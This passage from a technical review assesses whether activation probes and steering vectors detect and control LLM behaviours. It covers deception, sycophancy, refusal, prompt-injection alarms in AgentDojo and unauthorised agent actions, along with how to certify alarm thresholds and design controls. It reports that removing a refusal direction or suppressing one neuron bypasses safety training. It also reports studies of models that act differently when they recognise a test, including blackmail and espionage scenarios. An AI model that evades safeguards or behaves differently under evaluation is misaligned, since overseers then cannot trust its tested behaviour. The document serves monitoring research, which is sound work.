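Liu's explanation is that the direction for overthinking overlaps with the computation the model needs to answer. Removing the direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. So the direction matters for accuracy, but steering along it doesn't repair the reasoning. A small trained network that adjusts the activations non-linearly raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong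 (p = 0.025). Liu tried many interventions, so a result at that significance level needs replication.

Liu also suggests predicting success with a "specificity ratio", the share of a direction that doesn't overlap with the part common to all three error types. Refusal scores 0.999 and overthinking 0.119. But in a space of 4,096 dimensions, nearly any direction unrelated to medical errors would score close to 1, including random ones that have no useful effect. With only two behaviours to compare, the ratio isn't a substitute for testing the intervention.

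In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model of 3 million parameters on puzzles in which missing facts play no part. The model has to reach a target number by combining six given numbers. From 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, for example, it can make 425 as 10 × 50 − 75. If it starts with 6 × 75, it has to go back. Probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the working.

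The researchers steered with probe weights, mean differences and vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. In the comparison across sets of attention heads, the best results on 256 test problems came from an optimised vector, which improved 5 answers and worsened 3, and a mean difference, which improved 5 and worsened 4. Steering more often mainly worsened more answers. The optimised vectors failed even though they weren't built for detection, so choosing a better direction than the probe's may not be enough for this kind of task, at least when the intervention adds a fixed vector.

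*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in models that run the same layers several times. Seven ways of choosing the steering direction changed the outputs, but none consistently raised the success rate. One, trained by reinforcement learning, earned more reward during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks. Twelve tasks are far too few to rule out a modest benefit.

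The detectors in these experiments can still be useful without steering. Liu's correctness probe had an AUROC of only 0.61 on the test questions, but withholding the 40% of answers with the lowest probe scores raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points.

### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used one model, Llama-3.1-8B, to study deception, high-stakes conversations and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. They compared mean differences with trained probes, including an attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight most heavily.

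They measured the effect of steering in two ways. For the first, the model read a transcript without the behaviour and answered a yes-or-no question about whether the behaviour was present. The researchers steered the transcript's tokens and calculated

effect = (D_steered − D_without) / (D_with − D_without),

where D is the probability of "yes" minus that of "no". For example, if D is −0.6 for honest transcripts, 0.2 for deceptive ones and −0.2 for steered honest ones, the effect is 0.5. For the second measure, the model wrote its own reply under steering, and another language model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the reply showed the behaviour. Each rating is an average over 24 replies.

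The table gives results on datasets that differ from the training data. A steering strength of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour to the average activation with it.

| Behaviour and test set | Best probe's AUROC | Effect on the model's judgement at strength 2 (best direction) | Rating of the model's own replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, AI Liar | 0.99 | 0.05 | At most 1.4 points from 2.1 |
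| Deception, Roleplaying | 0.71 | 0.35 | At most 1.3 points from 6.7 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 0.77 | 1.34 | From 1.7 to at most 2.4 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic claims | 0.88 | 0.77 | Flat near 1, apart from one jump to 9.4 |

Detection was best on the AI Liar dataset, but steering had the smallest effect on the model's judgement there. For deception and high stakes, a trained probe was the best detector overall on the new data and the mean difference was the best steering direction, as in the Fraunhofer experiment. For sycophancy, by contrast, a mean difference taken at the last token was the best detector and the attention probe's direction was the best for steering.

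Bajwa and Poesio suspect that their data caused part of this reversal. The sycophantic and honest replies follow a template and differ mainly in the last word, so averaging over the whole reply dilutes the mean difference used for steering. Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with the last-token version, which was the best detector.

The last column matters most to someone who wants to change behaviour, and steering had little effect there. The exception is the mean difference for sycophancy at strength 1, which raised the sycophancy rating to 9.4. But coherence was rated only 4.2 at that setting, compared with 9.2 at half the strength, and the model's judgement moved in the opposite direction. A developer who looked only at the sycophancy rating would have counted this as a success. Steering did have a clear effect on high-stakes content when the prompts resembled the training data, raising the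 rating from 4.1 to 7.5, but this effect almost disappeared on real conversations.

All of these tests tried to induce a behaviour in examples that lacked it. A safety intervention would usually have to suppress a behaviour, and Bajwa and Poesio point out that inducing and suppressing may not work equally well. They also didn't check the ratings against human judgement.

### The refusal direction

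The best-known evidence that a detector can also steer a model comes from a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues of how chat models refuse harmful requests. According to Galeone and colleagues, the mean difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts separated the two kinds of prompt, and removing it from the activations also removed the refusals. The finding held across several models and encouraged the view that a direction that detects a behaviour will also control it.

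But *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that Arditi and colleagues selected this direction by removing candidate directions and checking whether the model stopped refusing, not by detection score. Galeone and colleagues built the format direction from the tokens it was meant to promote, then found that it also detects. Because both groups chose directions for their effect on the output, these successes are weak evidence that a direction chosen for detection will steer.

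*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) later split the refusal direction's two roles, finding one direction for whether a request is harmful, at the end of the user's instruction, and another for whether the model refuses. Steering along either can make a model refuse harmless requests, but in Qwen2 and Llama2 the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. In a task designed to tell them apart, steering along the two directions had opposite effects on the model's answers.

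*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the harm direction separates harmful from harmless requests by about five standard deviations, which would mean an AUROC above 0.999 if the scores are Gaussian. Yet its cosine with the refusal direction is only 0.16, so the two directions are nearly orthogonal. The office agent's engineers labelled its runs by permission, so their probe could likewise miss the direction that makes the agent ask first.

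Some evidence still favours a close link between detection and steering. Galeone and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, who found single neurons that detect harmful prompts about as well as a dedicated safety classifier. Suppressing one neuron bypassed safety training in seven models of up to 70 billion parameters. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that probe directions steered a robot-control model on all seven quantities tested, including distances to objects. The researchers first had to translate each direction through the component that turns activations into movements. In Li and colleagues' 2023 experiment, steering along truth-related directions made answers more truthful, though the mean-difference direction worked better than the probe's weights.

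### How far these results reach

A model can already refuse, abstain and leave out code fences, so steering only has to make these behaviours more likely. Answering a medical question correctly takes a chain of steps, and adding the same vector at every token has no obvious way to repair the step that went wrong. This may explain much of why steering succeeded in some cases and failed in others. It doesn't explain everything, because a model can also lie or flatter without any new knowledge, and steering barely changed those behaviours in Bajwa and Poesio's test.

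Most of the language models in these experiments have 9 billion parameters or fewer, and the experiments on larger models concern refusal. Detection improves somewhat with model size. Bajwa and Poesio cite a high-stakes probe whose AUROC rose from 0.887 in a model with 8 billion parameters to 0.916 in one with 70 billion. There is no similar comparison across sizes for steering, but the weaker effect on Gemma 2-9B shows that steering that works on a small model may need recalibrating on a larger one.

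Most of the tests add a single fixed direction, so they are good evidence against relying on that method untested, but not against every intervention on activations. We also can't estimate how often steering works by counting successes and failures, since several of these researchers set out to study the gap between detection and control. Tool-using agents, which a later section covers, raise further problems because changing one step affects all the steps after it.

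The table compares the main experiments. "Points" are percentage points of accuracy.

| Study and behaviour | Model | Steering sample | Detection | Result of steering | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galeone and colleagues, invented entities | Gemma 2-2B | 100 invented and 50 real entities | AUROC 1.000 | More fabrication with the mean difference; from about 70% to 40% with the vocabulary direction | Real entities; no random-direction results |
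| Galeone and colleagues, rotated direction | Gemma 2-2B | 60 invented and 55 real entities | Not reported | Refusals from 40% to 73% and from 13% to 60% | Real entities; no unrotated comparison |
| Galeone and colleagues, output format | Gemma 2-2B | 32 arithmetic queries | AUROC about 1 | Fences removed every time | 100 random and 10 irrelevant directions, none effective |
| Roy and colleagues, wrong trivia answers | Seven models, 117 million to 7 billion parameters | Wrong answers among 500 questions per model | AUROC 0.58 to 0.73 | 0% corrected | No random-direction or positive control |
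| Liu, medical overthinking | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,273 questions | AUROC 0.67 | −0.2 points when targeted by error type; −12.1 along the shared direction | Random directions; refusal as positive control |
| Nwadike and colleagues, number puzzles | 3 million parameters | 256 or 512 problems | AUROC about 0.94 | No consistent gain | Paired unsteered runs; random attention heads; optimised vectors |
| Bajwa and Poesio, three safety behaviours | Llama-3.1-8B | 24 replies per setting | AUROC 0.71 to 0.99 on new data | Model's judgement shifted; its replies mostly did not | Unsteered replies; both signs; coherence ratings |

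## Writing the claim and fixing the alarm threshold before the test

Some of the steering results above are hard to interpret because they lack a comparison. Roy and colleagues' trivia test, for example, had no positive control. Writing down the claim before the test shows which comparisons the test needs. It also stops a developer from later choosing whichever threshold or outcome gave the best result.

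### The Operational Validity Contract

Gao proposes a written claim with eight fields, called an Operational Validity Contract, for probes that raise alarms. The table shows how Gao filled in the fields for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in the output of an agent's tools. The probe predicts whether the agent will carry out the planted instructions.

| Field | What it fixes | Entry for AgentDojo |
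|---|---|---|
| Target | The behaviour or state to predict | The agent carries out the planted instruction |
| Observability | What a competing detector may read at the same moment | Everything visible up to and including the planted text |
| Identity | What must not appear in both the training and test data | The user's task |
| Timing | When the detector produces its score | Just after the agent reads the planted text, before it acts |
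| Unit | What an alarm is paid for | One attack case, attempted ten times |
| Comparator | The competing detector | Word statistics, tool metadata and forecasts from a larger language model |
| Calibration | The data and rule that set the threshold | Separate cases, using the highest score among each case's safe attempts |
| Cost | Computing, human review and losses from intervening | False alarms and detections counted; cost of intervening not measured |

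The identity field is meant to prevent testing on material already used in training. In one dataset that Gao used, 207 of the 969 requests in the official test set also appeared in the training set. Gao therefore reported results separately for the 762 new ones.

The comparator matters because a model computes its activations from the text it has read, so anything a probe finds in them is, in principle, also available to a detector that reads the same text. Beating a weak text detector therefore doesn't show that the probe has found a hidden intention. The probe may still be more practical, since it can need less compute or fewer training examples.

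With the fields filled in, Gao assigns the evidence to one of three levels:

- **Representation accessibility:** the probe ranks new cases well.
- **Restricted predictive value:** the probe also improves on a competitive detector with the same information at the same moment.
- **Alarm-policy validity:** a threshold fixed in advance keeps false alarms within budget on new units and detects enough harmful cases, in a test with enough of both kinds. The developer must also have declared what alarms cost.

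Whether intervening helps remains a separate verdict, which good alarms can't establish. A successful intervention doesn't raise the detector's level either.

### Counting alarms per task

An agent's detector may score every step, but the user suffers the interruption once per task. Suppose a harmless task has n steps and the detector fires on each with probability p. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

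1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a detector has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each harmless step, and steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6% over five steps, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over 20. A detector that seems to meet a 5% false-alarm limit would therefore interrupt about two in five harmless ten-step tasks.

Steps in the same task are rarely independent. With a 5% alarm rate per step, the rate per ten-step task can range from 5%, if the detector fires on every step of the tasks it flags, to 50%, if no task has more than one alarm. We can't work out where a system lies in this range from the per-step rate, however many steps we collect, because that rate leaves out how the alarms cluster, so we have to count whole tasks. If the office agent's steps were independent, a 5% rate per ten-step run would require a rate of 0.51% per step.

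Thresholds can also be calibrated on whole tasks. *E-valuator* (2025) records the highest score at any step of each harmless run and sets the threshold from these maxima. A run triggers an alarm exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold, so the method works for runs of different lengths and with any correlation between steps. *ConfGuard* (2026) found a related problem in agents that plan machine maintenance. Thresholds set on individual time windows, with a 5% target, produced 9.8% false abstentions on average for machines that ran until they failed. Calibrating over whole trajectories brought the monitors within the target.

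The right unit depends on how the firm will use the agent. If the system retries a failed task ten times and someone reviews any alarm, the ten attempts form one unit. If each task runs once, combining ten attempts gives the wrong rate.

### Certifying a threshold

Setting the threshold at the score that 5% of harmless test runs exceed does not guarantee staying within a 5% false-alarm budget, because those runs are only a sample. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated datasets, and the true false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in about half of them.

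They solve this by setting the threshold higher, using harmless cases that played no part in training the detector. Suppose we have m such cases and use their highest score as the threshold. The true false-alarm rate can exceed 5% only if all m cases happened to come from the lower-scoring 95% of harmless cases. The probability of this is 0.95ᵐ, which first falls below 5% at m = 59. For a false-alarm budget α and an accepted probability δ of exceeding it, the minimum is

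m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

At 95% confidence, a 10% budget needs 29 harmless units, a 5% budget needs 59, and a 1% budget needs 299. A better detector doesn't lower these numbers. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) describes 59 as a common minimum for simulation runs in nuclear engineering.

More harmless units allow a lower threshold. If we use the r-th highest score, the probability that the true false-alarm rate exceeds α is at most

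Σⱼ₌₀ʳ⁻¹ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units from m. With 100 units and a 5% budget, this allows the second-highest score, so only one of the 100 lies above the threshold. With 372 units, it allows the 12th-highest.

The office probe fired on 45 of 900 harmless runs. If the engineers used those runs to set the threshold, they can be 95% confident only that the false-alarm rate is below about 6.4%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 5%, they would have to raise the threshold until only about 34 of the 900 runs exceeded it. The probe might then detect fewer than 80% of unauthorised runs.

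In *CURA* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer, lowering the certified false-alarm budget from 10% to 5% reduced false alarms from 6.6% to 2.4%, but also reduced the share of failing runs caught from 42.3% to 28.2%. The false-alarm figures come from replaying the thresholds on the calibration data, so they don't show how well the thresholds work on new runs. The certificate covers only false alarms. *Learn then Bet* (2026) describes a newer method that also bounds missed detections.

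All these calculations assume that the calibration units are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases in use. A threshold that keeps adjusting itself to hold the alarm rate at 5% avoids the second assumption, but *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) proves that it also adjusts to a slowly developing fault. The alarm rate then stays at 5% and the fault goes unnoticed. It is safer to lock the threshold and investigate if the alarm rate changes.

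### Four audits of activation probes

Gao applied the contract in four settings:

- **High-stakes inputs:** the probe detects high-stakes requests, using the dataset by McKenzie and colleagues.
- **Refusals:** the probe predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request.
- **AgentDojo:** the prediction task in the table above.
- **ST-WebAgentBench:** the probe predicts whether an agent will fail at a task in SuiteCRM, a web application for managing customers.

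The table gives results for probes that use activations alone. The rates are per operational unit.

| Setting and probe | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | 5% budget: false alarms / detection | 10% budget: false alarms / detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.94 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.93 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 100 | 0.80 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
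| AgentDojo, average over tokens | 100 | 0.92 (single attempts) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold |

The second AgentDojo probe, which averages activations over the whole request, is the clearest example of a probe that has a good AUROC but is useless as an alarm. At the 5% setting, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack at least once, and at the 10% setting it detected four.

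The last-token probe's 10% threshold had a certified upper bound of 8.9% on false alarms, yet the probe raised them in 14 of 75 test cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, a result at least this bad would occur about 0.2% of the time. The test cases probably differed from the calibration cases, which would mean the certificate no longer applied. The text-based comparator and a combination of text and activations both had false-alarm rates of 20.0%, so the failure wasn't limited to probes.

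In ST-WebAgentBench, 23 harmless calibration units were too few for either false-alarm budget. In such cases, Gao's rule sets the threshold to infinity, so the detector never fires. A dashboard would then show a false-alarm rate of zero, which is why Gao records the result as an abstention.

The high-stakes result also reflects a shortage of calibration data. With 69 harmless units, only the highest score could serve as the 5% threshold, and the actual false-alarm rate was about 1%. More units might have allowed a lower threshold and better detection. The refusal probe had 372 units, and Gao attributes its misses at the 5% setting mainly to overlap between the scores of the two classes.

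Combining activations with the text-based detector raised detection at the 5% setting by 26 percentage points for high-stakes inputs and 11 for refusals. Both therefore reached restricted predictive value. AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench reached only representation accessibility. No setting reached alarm-policy validity, for which Gao had required a detection rate of at least 80%.

Gao also found that improving the AUROC can be the wrong goal. Training the refusal probe to do well at low false-alarm rates lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao obtained this exploratory result after seeing the test data. A version aimed at the 5% setting made detection worse.

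The two agent tests used only one layer of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and AgentDojo covered only one kind of attack. AgentDojo also had 38 positive cases, short of the 40 Gao had required in advance, though two more could hardly have changed the result for a probe that detected none of the 38. A bigger limitation is that the test made ten attempts per case, which makes it harsher than a deployment that runs each task once. With one attempt per case, the text-based detector caught five of 14 attacks at the 5% setting, compared with two of 38 in the main test. These results are a reason to check each alarm at its threshold, but they don't show how often probes fail in general.

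### Adding the intervention to the claim

Apart from cost, Gao's eight fields describe only the detector. To validate an intervention, the developer must also specify what it does, on which tasks, and what result would count as success.

The intended outcome should be a change in the world, such as fewer folders sent without permission, rather than a lower probe score. The population is the set of tasks and the model version to which the claim applies. For steering, the strength includes the layer and the size of the push, and for an alarm it is the action taken, from blocking a single call to stopping the session. A developer can try several strengths but should choose one on separate data before the final test, because the best of several may look good by luck.

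The test also needs a version without the intervention. The detector can still run on the same tasks and record its scores, provided nothing acts on them. Without this comparison, a drop in unauthorised actions could be credited to the intervention when it came from easier tasks or a newer model.

Comparing an intervention with a simple alternative, such as intervening at random, shows how much the detector contributes. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), a monitor stopped an agent from answering when it detected signs of trouble. The share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. But the monitor withheld a third of all answers, and withholding the same number at random would have lowered the share to 37.1%. Only about four of the 23 percentage points came from the monitor's ability to pick out wrong answers.

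Comparing an intervention with random alarms can't replace comparing it with never intervening. In the robot tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, five of 15 combinations of monitor and test set did better than random alarms at the same rate, but none did better than never intervening.

For an agent, the easiest alternative is often a written rule in its instructions. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) adds a short set of safety rules to an agent's system prompt, then checks whether the agent still completes harmless tasks. The check is necessary because an agent that refuses everything would also follow the rules. Steering and alarms need the same check, so the claim needs to include a limit on each side effect that matters.

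Showing that an intervention stays within a side-effect limit takes more data than one might expect. *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how language models adapt to a user's state, recorded six safety failures in 72 cases with its adaptation policy and one in 72 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points, so the policy could have done no harm or caused about 16 extra failures per 100 cases. "No significant difference" would be a poor acceptance rule here, because a small test can meet it even when the harm is large. A better rule requires the unfavourable end of the interval to stay within the limit.

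### How many successes rule out a rare failure

If an intervention fires on 299 independent occasions and works every time, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such occasions. If the failure rate were 1% or higher, the probability of 299 successes in a row would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. This is the same formula as for certifying a threshold, with failures in place of false alarms.

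*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a shortcut for such cases. If a complication hasn't occurred in n operations, and n is above 30, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n. Twenty blocked calls without a failure are too few for the shortcut, but the exact formula gives an upper 95% limit of 14% on the failure rate.

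Passing this test is difficult even for an intervention that meets the requirement. One that fails 0.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of completing 299 occasions without a failure. A developer can allow one failure instead, but then needs 473 occasions to support the same claim. The developer must choose before the test, because extending a failed test from 299 to 473 occasions gives the intervention a second chance to pass and lowers the confidence below 95%.

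Repeating the test has a similar problem. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, discuss software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The software must handle 4,603 demands without a failure to show with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000. If it fails, engineers fix the fault and might run the same test again from zero. Starting over gives them no credit for earlier successes, but it also ignores the evidence from the failure. Even without a fix, the software would eventually pass if they kept repeating the test.

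Littlewood and Wright instead make the length of the next test depend on when the failure occurred. If the software fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version must handle another 5,635 without a failure. If it fails on the 4,602nd, the repaired version must handle only 2,033 more. Their calculation assumes that the repair doesn't introduce a worse fault, which is harder to justify when the repair is retraining a model.

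The occasions must also be independent. Thirty tasks with ten near-identical blocked calls each don't provide 300 independent occasions, so the office firm should count runs rather than calls. Its probe gives correct alarms in 80 of every 1,000 runs, so collecting 299 correct alarms takes about 3,740 runs. This sample provides no evidence about the 20% of unauthorised runs that the probe misses.

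### A card for the office agent

The firm in the running example wants to block calls that the probe flags. Its claim card might look like this, with invented numbers as before.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | The agent takes an action for which it lacks permission |
| Observability | All messages, files and tool results the agent has read so far |
| Identity | No task template or document appears in more than one of the training, calibration and test sets |
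| Timing | Before each tool call goes out |
| Unit | One run, however many alarms it contains |
| Comparator | A text monitor that reads the same material |
| Calibration | 900 separate harmless runs; threshold at the 46th-highest run maximum; false-alarm rate below 7% with 95% confidence |
| Cost | Computing time, interruptions to users and unfinished tasks |
| Intervention and strength | Block the flagged call and make the agent ask the user; stop the run at the third alarm |
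| Intended outcome | Fewer runs in which an unauthorised action goes through, according to tool logs and reviewers who can't see the probe's scores |
| Population | 4,000 new tasks from ordinary office use, including 3,000 that need no further permission; current model version |
| Comparison with doing nothing | The same tasks, with the probe running but nothing blocked |
| Cheap alternative | The same tasks, with nothing blocked and a written rule to ask before sharing files outside the firm |
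| Side-effect limit | Completion of the 3,000 tasks that need no further permission falls by at most 3 percentage points |
| Acceptance rule | (a) Runs with an unauthorised action fall by at least 5 percentage points compared with doing nothing; (b) they are rarer than under the written rule; (c) the side-effect limit holds; (d) no unauthorised action goes through in the first 299 runs with a correct alarm |

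Conditions (a) to (c) must hold at the unfavourable end of the 95% interval. If blocking achieved the forecast reduction from 10% to 2%, the interval for the reduction would be about 7 to 9 points with 4,000 runs in each version, and the intervention would meet (a). If half the correct alarms came too late, the reduction would be only 4 points, and the intervention would fail (a) and almost certainly (d).

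The side-effect limit largely determines how many tasks the test needs. If the agent normally completes 90% of the 3,000 tasks, the interval for a change in completion rate is about 1.5 points either way, so the intervention can pass with an observed drop of up to 1.5 points. With only 900 tasks, the interval would be 2.8 points either way, and even a harmless intervention would often fail.

In 4,000 runs, the firm can expect about 320 correct alarms. If it gets fewer than 299, condition (d) remains undecided and the firm has to collect more runs. Following Gao's procedure, it should record the threshold before opening the test set, use that set only once, and keep runs that crash instead of replacing them. If the intervention fails and the engineers lower the threshold or change the blocking rule, the new version needs a new card and new tasks.

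## Testing whether the intervention itself causes the change

If the office firm steers its agent and unauthorised actions become rarer than in unsteered runs of the same tasks, the steering probably caused the drop. But steering of the same size in any direction might have done the same, for instance by making the agent too confused to finish what it started. To attribute the drop to the chosen direction, the developer needs matched controls, which are sham interventions of the same size and form that lack the feature thought to cause the effect.

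The table lists seven tests in a sensible order. The first needs only stored activations, and the others need new runs of the model.

| Test | Explanation it rules out | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data and shuffled labels | The direction fits accidents of the examples | On new cases, the AUROC is no higher than with shuffled labels |
| Random directions of equal size | Any push would do | Random directions change the behaviour about as much |
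| Directions from an irrelevant contrast | Any difference between two texts would do | A contrast about something else has a similar effect |
| Several strengths | One lucky setting, or a broken model | The effect appears at one strength only, or only when the answers fall apart |
| Adding and subtracting | General disruption | Both signs change the behaviour in the same way |
| Removal | The model doesn't normally use the direction | The behaviour continues without it |
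| Competing target | The direction controls something broader than its name | A direction built for a rival target does the same |

### Checking the direction on new data

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will give up a correct answer when the user objects. Two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters answered trivia questions, read an objection such as "Are you sure?", and answered again. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 42% and 43% of cases.

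In a pilot with one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the mean difference separated the cases where the model gave in from those where it did not, with an AUROC of 0.81. But the pilot had only 52 cases, and each case had 1,536 activations per layer. With so many more activations than cases, a mean difference can separate the cases used to compute it under almost any labelling. When Aamir and Bin Adil scored the cases from each question with a mean difference computed from the other questions, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They held out whole questions because cases from the same question share most of their text.

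The researchers then shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the whole procedure to measure the AUROC it gives with meaningless labels. They set the threshold two standard deviations above the shuffled average. With the full data, Qwen reached 0.582 against a threshold of 0.574, and Llama-3.2-1B reached 0.548 against 0.581. Qwen's figure is the best of 28 layers, so exceeding the threshold by 0.008 is weak evidence. As a positive control, the researchers used the same procedure to detect whether the prompt contained an objection at all. It did so perfectly in both models, which shows that the method can find a direction where one exists.

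Aamir and Bin Adil decided in advance to run causal tests only if the AUROC reached 0.70. It didn't, so they never intervened on the model. That threshold is too strict as a general rule, because it would have ruled out the mean difference that steered Gemma in Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness test. An AUROC no better than with shuffled labels, as in Llama, is a stronger reason to stop. The result also covers only two very small models and one position in the text, just before the second answer.

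Testing with shuffled labels reveals overfitting, but not whether a probe has learned the wrong thing. One forum post describes a probe for whether a model believes it is being monitored. The probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.50 when the researcher deleted a single tag from the prompt. Deleting an equally long random stretch of text made little difference, so the probe was detecting the tag.

The developer's choice of held-out data matters for the same reason. In another forum post, an independent researcher tried to predict, before Gemma 2-2B began to answer, whether it would cheat on a coding task. Probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90 within each test condition, but did little better than chance on conditions left out of the training data. The office firm should therefore hold out whole types of task, since its agent will be given new ones.

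### Random directions of equal size

Suppose the office firm assembles a stress set of tasks designed to elicit unauthorised actions. Without steering, the agent takes an unauthorised action in 40% of these runs. Steering along the chosen direction cuts this to 25%. The engineers then steer along 20 random directions of the same length, at the same layer and tokens, and the rate averages 33%. So 7 of the 15 percentage points of the reduction come from steering at all, and only 8 come from the choice of direction.

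The average isn't enough to judge whether those 8 points could be luck. The engineers also need to see where the chosen direction ranks. Suppose the 20 random directions gave these rates, in per cent:

27, 28, 29, 30, 30, 31, 31, 32, 32, 33, 33, 34, 34, 34, 35, 35, 36, 37, 39, 40.

The chosen direction, at 25%, beats them all. If it were no better than a random one, it would be equally likely to take any of the 21 places, so the probability of first place would be 1/21, or 4.8%. In general,

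p = (1 + b) / (1 + m),

where m is the number of random directions and b is how many of them do at least as well as the chosen one. If a single random direction had reached 24%, p would be 2/21, or 9.5%. With only five random directions, p can't be lower than 17% however good the chosen direction is, while 99 allow it to go down to 1%.

The rank doesn't measure the size of the effect. If each rate comes from 200 runs, the 8-point effect has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 14 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the 200 runs with the chosen direction. Running that direction 800 times would narrow the interval to about 5 to 11 points, whereas adding more random directions would hardly narrow it.

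The comparison must also be fair. If the engineers picked the best of 20 combinations of layer and strength for the chosen direction, they can run the same search for every random direction or, with less compute, fix the settings and compare all the directions on new tasks.

Pushes of equal length may not disrupt the model equally either, because it may be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. Sadeghi and Becker therefore matched pushes by how much they changed the model's predictions on neutral text. The office engineers should also check how many tasks the agent completes. If random pushes reduce both unauthorised actions and finished tasks, the agent has become less capable rather than more careful.

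Comparison with random directions is a weak test for some behaviours. For example, none of Galeone and colleagues' 100 random directions removed code fences, so any direction that did would have stood out. The test matters most when disruption alone can produce the desired result, as it can when success means that the agent doesn't do something.

When an alarm triggers the intervention, the equivalent control is to set off the alarm at random. To test a training penalty based on a probe, the developer can repeat the run with a penalty from a probe fitted to shuffled labels.

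### Directions from an irrelevant contrast

A random direction is an imperfect control for a steering direction because the two differ in more than meaning. Developers usually build a steering direction from the difference in activations between two sets of texts, so it lies where the model's activations vary, while a random vector in thousands of dimensions mostly doesn't. A closer control is a direction built the same way from two sets of texts whose difference has nothing to do with the behaviour.

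Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the safety of advanced AI, ran this control on the open model GLM-5 while replicating a method Anthropic uses in its safety tests. A model may behave well only because it recognises a test, so testers steer it away from the idea that it is being evaluated and check whether it starts to misbehave. In the scenario, an agent has an opportunity to blackmail someone.

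*UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, Smith's AI-generated news summary of the team's forum post, reports that steering along one control direction changed the blackmail rate about as much as steering along the evaluation direction. The control came from two sentences about a woman putting a book on the top or the bottom shelf. The model usually resorted to blackmail when steered toward the bottom shelf, but when steered toward the top shelf, it often said that it was in an evaluation and did not blackmail anyone. The team had used mathematics and tool-use benchmarks to check that steering wasn't simply ruining the model's general abilities.

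A control doesn't have to leave the behaviour unchanged, so Smith is wrong to conclude that irrelevant contrasts are an invalid baseline because they aren't neutral. The control is run to find out whether an irrelevant direction, such as one for bookshelves, has as much effect as the evaluation direction. If it does, the experiment gives no reason to credit the evaluation content. One irrelevant contrast shouldn't be treated as representative, so it is better to build many and rank the chosen direction among them, as with random directions.

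The AISI team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes of behaviour under testing. An Anthropic system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum thread, reports that random controls had substantially smaller effects than the main steering vector. The disagreement could come from different models or from different controls, since random directions are the weaker control. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (2026) offers a cleaner test. The researchers trained a model to behave differently under evaluation, for example by adding type hints to Python code only then. They therefore knew how it should behave when it didn't think it was being tested, and steering did make it act as if deployed. This shows that such a direction can have the effect it is named for in a model built for the purpose, but not that the direction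 worked that way in GLM-5.

### Several strengths and both signs

If a direction controls a behaviour, a stronger push should usually have a larger effect, and the opposite push should have the opposite effect. Testing several strengths protects against relying on an isolated result, such as the jump in Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy ratings.

The forum post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports tests of this kind on Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers built a steering direction from prompts that differed in whether a script or a human would grade the answer. Steering toward script grading made the model more willing to have a person killed in one scenario and to commit corporate espionage in another, and steering toward human grading made it less willing. But in a blackmail scenario, the only effect was that steering toward script grading slightly improved the model's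 behavior.

A commenter repeated part of the experiment and added one random direction of the same length. The table gives misbehaviour rates in per cent. Negative strengths push toward the human grader in the first and third rows. The sign is arbitrary for the random direction.

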